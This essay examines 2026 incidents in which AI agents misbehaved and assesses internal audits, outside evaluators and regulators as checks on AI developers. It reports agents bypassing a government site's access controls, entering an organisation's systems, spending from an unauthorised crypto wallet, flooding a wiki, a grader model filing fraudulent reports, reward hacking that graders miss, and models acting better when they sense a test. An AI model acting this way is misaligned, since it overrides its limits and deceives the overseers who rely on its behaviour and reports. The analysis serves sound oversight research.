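OpenAI's 2026 disclosures concern incidents involving agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. The company set up a public page for these incidents after the July hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by 16 October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

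In a June case that OpenAI rated critical, a government website blocked an agent's request for data. The agent bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether its actions were "ethical", but it went ahead. In another critical case that month, an agent looking up public data gained access to an organization's internal systems and changed them. During a test on 26 June, another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Its reasoning was that the wallet's details were public and the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

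The way OpenAI scores its agents may be part of the cause. In the hospital case, the grader was another AI model, and it did not consistently flag the agent's behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, thinks earlier training probably rewarded cheating that the graders missed, because a scoring program that does not see the cheating "pays out anyway" (quoted in Forlini).

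Training can reinforce cheating even when the grader catches most of it. Suppose honest work succeeds on 30% of a set of very hard tasks, while cheating always produces a convincing result. If the grader catches 60% of the cheating and gives it no reward, cheating is still rewarded 40% of the time, so training will favour it. The grader would have to catch more than 70% of the cheating for honest work to be rewarded more often.

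OpenAI responded by improving its graders and blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation. The block resembles a hard limit on orders, because it should work even if nobody understands why an agent misbehaves. It does not help once customers use an agent on the live internet.

### More reports, or more incidents?

OpenAI's count of 19 cases depends on how thoroughly it has searched, as well as on how its agents behave. It has extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, and it learned of three of the four cases it added in mid-October only in August or September. The small number of cases since June does not prove that its agents have improved, because it may not have discovered later ones yet.

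A company's silence about incidents can be weak evidence that it has had none, as Google's case shows. In late July 2026, Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular described the breaches as a single issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately, Google last. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Until that September, ranking developers by their published incidents would have rated Google too favourably.

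OpenAI's openness also came partly from outside pressure. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it published six more incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

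### Which failures are new?

| Case | Specify | Predict | Detect | Intervene | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Failed: the reward favoured pleasing answers | Failed | Failed before launch, passed within three days of it | Passed: staff restored the old version | Failed before launch, passed afterwards |
| Claude, 2025 | Passed: Anthropic wanted equal quality on all servers | Failed: one repair exposed another fault | Failed for several weeks | Partly passed: repairs worked but came in stages | Passed |
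| Grok, May 2025 | Failed: the prompt did not reflect xAI's policy | – | Unclear | Passed: xAI reversed the change by the next day | Failed: somebody bypassed the review |
| Google's training run | Failed: the penalty covered the reasoning by accident | Failed | Partly passed: a later analysis found the effect | – | Passed: Google avoids such penalties |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Failed: a grader accepted some forbidden methods | Failed | Failed: often months late | Failed: the agents had already acted | Partly passed: new controls, but late disclosure |

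Much of this resembles the earlier failures. Grok's prompt was changed without review, as were the parameters at Two Sigma. User ratings misled OpenAI about GPT-4o much as the number of queries could have misled Bing, and Anthropic took weeks to trace a fault that its tests had missed. Nothing in these accounts resembles Meta's limit on the revenue it would give up to remove scam ads. That is weak evidence that AI developers have no such limits, because Meta's became public through leaked documents and a company is unlikely to disclose one voluntarily.

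Several features of the AI incidents have no real precedent in the earlier cases. One is that failures happened during testing. Testing is normally the safe stage, which is why European rules require trading firms to test algorithms away from the live system. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that all six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September involved unreleased models and happened during training or evaluation. A developer that relies on tests to decide whether an agent is safe to release must first ensure that the tests can be run safely.

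The agents also got past obstacles, so a control that would stop an ordinary program may only delay an agent. A simple limit would have stopped Knight's router, but when the government website blocked OpenAI's agent, the agent found another way in.

Developers' detection tools can also fail in a new way. Knight's risk monitor fell behind in heavy trading, whereas Google's accidental penalty trained a model to leave evidence out of the reasoning that developers read. On 6 October 2026, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation.

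## What does this record imply for the oversight of advanced AI inside companies?

Feeds, ad auctions and trading programs are useful precedents for advanced AI only if advanced AI would fail for similar reasons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known case that it would. He argues that social media feeds already show what happens when software optimizes a badly chosen objective, because they have learned to change the people who use them.

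### Do feeds learn to change their users?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell considers a feed built to maximize clicks. It can get more clicks by showing people what they like, or by changing what they like so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so a feed that learns from clicks may push its users towards extremes. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the software has no understanding of politics.

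Suppose a user always clicks on 10% of calm posts. They click on 8% of angry posts at first, but 15% after seeing 20 of them.

| What the feed shows | Clicks on the first 20 posts | Clicks on the next 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only calm posts | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Only angry posts | 1.6 | 12.0 | 13.6 |

A system that scores one post at a time never shows an angry post, because 8% is lower than 10%. Only a system that counts later clicks would accept fewer clicks at first. The main objection to Russell's argument about how feeds work is that most ranking systems add up predictions of a user's immediate reactions and don't score how a post will change the user.

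The objection does not cover every system. In 2019, Google engineers reported testing a recommender on YouTube that used reinforcement learning. This method can give a recommendation credit for what the user watches afterwards. In a simulation by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a system of that type learned to polarize its artificial users early on because this made them easier to predict later.

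Engineers can also select for long-term effects that the software itself does not plan for. In the example, an A/B test that stopped after 20 posts would favour calm posts, and one that ran for all 100 would favour angry ones. Longer tests are a good defence against slow harm only if the metric records the harm. If the metric is clicks, a longer test selects the feed that changes its users.

The evidence from real feeds is thinner. The experiments that switched ranked feeds on or off at Facebook, Instagram and X measured people's political attitudes. They did not test whether users had become more predictable, or whether a feed had changed users because changing them increased engagement. The clearest known case of a company optimizing for how its users will change is Google's work on ad blindness, which led it to show fewer ads.

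Russell's mechanism is therefore possible, but nobody has shown it operating in a deployed feed. His broader warning, that a system may exploit whatever its objective leaves out, has better support. OpenAI's agent bypassed a government website's access controls to finish a task, which is closer to what he fears than anything known about a feed.

### What carries over, and what is new

Three pressures from the earlier cases apply to AI developers. They compete for customers, as Facebook did when it would not launch a correction that lowered engagement. They train models on proxies such as users' ratings. They change their systems constantly, so one repair can expose another fault, as happened with Claude in 2025.

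The systems themselves differ more. Knight's router could only send orders, so a limit on orders would have contained any fault in it. A general-purpose model can write software, use websites and make payments, and no single limit covers all of these. Some of its actions are also irreversible, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of the dangers from its own models, treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also distinguishes monitoring that reviews a model's activity afterwards from measures that block an action, much as Knight's risk display differed from Citigroup's hard blocks.

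AI developers have one advantage because many models write out their reasoning, a record that feeds and routers never left. Google's accidental penalty showed how easily training can spoil that record.

A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the group and OpenAI have shown that awareness of being evaluated affects what models do. Anthropic's report lists as one limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

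Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, except when it recognizes that it is being tested, which it does in 90% of tests. In 1,000 tests it will break the rule about twice, which suggests a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate in ordinary use. Running 10,000 tests would narrow the margin of error around 0.2% without bringing the estimate closer to 2%. By contrast, Knight's old code would have misbehaved in any test that activated it.

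Finally, AI now does much of the work of building AI, which makes it harder to sustain the usual safeguard for software, review by a second person. Suppose ten engineers make 50 changes a day and spend 20 minutes reviewing each one. Review takes about a fifth of their working time. If AI lets them make 500 changes, equally careful review would take 167 hours a day, but ten people work only about 80. The company must then review less carefully, slow down, or let AI review AI's work. The last option takes little of the engineers' time, but a reviewing model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. Anthropic's August report includes a review of its risk assessment by Claude, the model being assessed.

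### Authority to stop, and a second pair of eyes

OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o although some of its testers felt uneasy about it, so whoever has the authority to stop a launch also has to know when to use it. When staff at Tyler Capital could no longer monitor a trading system properly, the head of trading shut it down even though it was still trading normally. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for agents and halt any run whose monitoring fails, without waiting for evidence of misbehaviour.

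Release is also too late to check for some dangers. The six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 all involved unreleased models. Anthropic's August report describes a review before the company's own staff start using a model. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, assessed whole companies instead of single models. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, and METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of release plans.

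Review by a second person would probably have caught Knight's incomplete installation. Review failed at xAI because someone could bypass it. Software that refused unapproved changes could have prevented that. Two Sigma's tickets show that a review also has to cover what a change does, not only who is making it.

### Auditors, boards and thresholds

Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, has proposed that developers adopt the three lines model, a standard scheme in corporate risk management. The first line is the staff who build and run a product and manage its risks day to day. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the first two are doing their jobs. The auditors report to the board of directors, so the executives whose work they examine cannot quietly drop their findings.

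In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also warns that audits slow people down, that executives may capture the auditors, and that the results depend on whether individual auditors can recognize bad practices.

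Citigroup had all three lines of defense in 2022: the trading desk, a separate risk team and internal auditors. The auditors had warned about unchecked overrides of soft blocks 21 months before the erroneous order, and the order still went through. For an AI developer, the lesson is that each audit finding needs an owner, a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

Anthropic has tried something similar. In 2025 a separate internal team reviewed the company's assessment of whether its models might sabotage its work, and METR reviewed it from outside, with access to unpublished material and interviews with staff. Outside review can also catch simple mistakes. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR judged the report's own evidence inadequate and agreed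 that the risk was very low only because of evidence from elsewhere.

Board committees have a weaker record. Researchers found no detectable reduction in risk at the US banks that the Dodd-Frank Act required to create risk committees. A committee at an AI company might do better if it gets information that executives have not filtered. One group of outside assessors will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee on the board of OpenAI's foundation, but it is not known whether the committee will act on them.

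Developers use safety frameworks to try to settle some decisions in advance. They name a dangerous capability, set a threshold for it and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches that threshold. As with a trading firm's limit on order size, the advantage is that people choose the threshold before they are under pressure to ignore it. But software can check an order against a limit instantly, while deciding whether AI has dramatically accelerated a company's research takes months of judgement. The company making that judgement also has an interest in the answer.

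### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge that month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and requires them to hold no equity in the company. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require some redactions.

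On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff may examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

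The terms of these assessments vary a good deal, as do those of METR's earlier work. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, though the company removed nothing.

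| Assessment | What the assessors could examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | One model, with its raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, documents and interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
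| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December 2026 | Selected models, tests and transcripts | No published results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Training, evaluations and internal use, within an agreed scope | Staff not on an approved list cannot speak freely |

The limit on Transluce's results matters because of where OpenAI's incidents happened. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model misbehaves, the board's committee will learn of it, but not the public.

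Apollo's six assessors want to know whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could tell. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee outside the approved list contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, whose group Nightingale had exposed the agents' posts on a German wiki, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

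Much of what went wrong in the earlier cases would have been visible only in that kind of material. Two Sigma's senior engineer called the open database dangerous in a written message, and internal documents revealed Meta's limit on lost revenue. An assessor who sees models and test results, but not staff conversations, is well placed to find technical faults but would struggle to discover that a decision was never made. Nightingale's researchers have warned that the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

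### How fast was Anthropic's research accelerating?

The most informative result so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Such a speedup matters for control because a developer whose models help build their successors has less time to notice a fault before the next model inherits it.

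Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's study, which occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

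The public part of the evidence is a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could report where a redaction mattered but not what it concealed.

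METR also compared this evidence with Anthropic's public report from August, which described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes more uncertainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one indicator implied 1.97. Calling 1.97 "less than two" is accurate, but most readers would picture something lower. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

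The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that it looked as though the threshold had been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

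This case is milder than Meta's or Knight's. Nobody was harmed, and Anthropic gave METR the private report that revealed the difference. But METR published its review almost four months after the date of the models it covered. If progress had doubled in speed, Anthropic had by then made about eight months of progress at the old rate.

### Can a company be trusted to check itself?

The older cases cannot settle the technical question of how to control advanced AI, because nobody at Knight faced a system that might recognize a test or find a way around a barrier. A rule that would have stopped Knight's router offers no assurance about an agent with general abilities. The record is more relevant to how companies behave. The prompt change at xAI bypassed review, and GPT-4o launched after a doubt was overruled. Neither failure depended on how intelligent the model was. An organization that can't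 review a change to a text file is unlikely to do better with a system that is harder to oversee.

People who trust internal oversight can point to real successes. Google learned how ads were changing its users and showed fewer ads. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days. Anthropic gave outsiders access and let them publish an awkward conclusion. In each case the company wanted the repair, or could at least accept it.

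The case for giving outsiders power over companies rests on what companies do when fixing a problem is expensive. Meta decided against verifying its advertisers worldwide, but verified them in Taiwan once the government threatened fines. X replaced the auditor that had criticized it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. The comparison with bank supervisors fails on the last point, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR acknowledges the social ties, and its finding about the August report suggests that they have not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic, but it could do so only because Anthropic had chosen to show it the evidence.

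Legal power does not guarantee effective oversight either. US regulators investigated JPMorgan's surveillance for years without finding that some of the bank's orders never reached the software, and Citigroup had two regulators in London. These regulators could demand documents but did not know which ones to ask for. METR's staff have that knowledge but no legal right to the documents. For advanced AI, combining legal power with expertise seems more promising than relying on either alone, although no country has yet tested this on the evidence that Anthropic withheld from METR's readers.

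A committee of the British Parliament is trying to obtain that evidence and asked Anthropic in November for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. White added that Amodei wants legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the report but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to Parliament in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.
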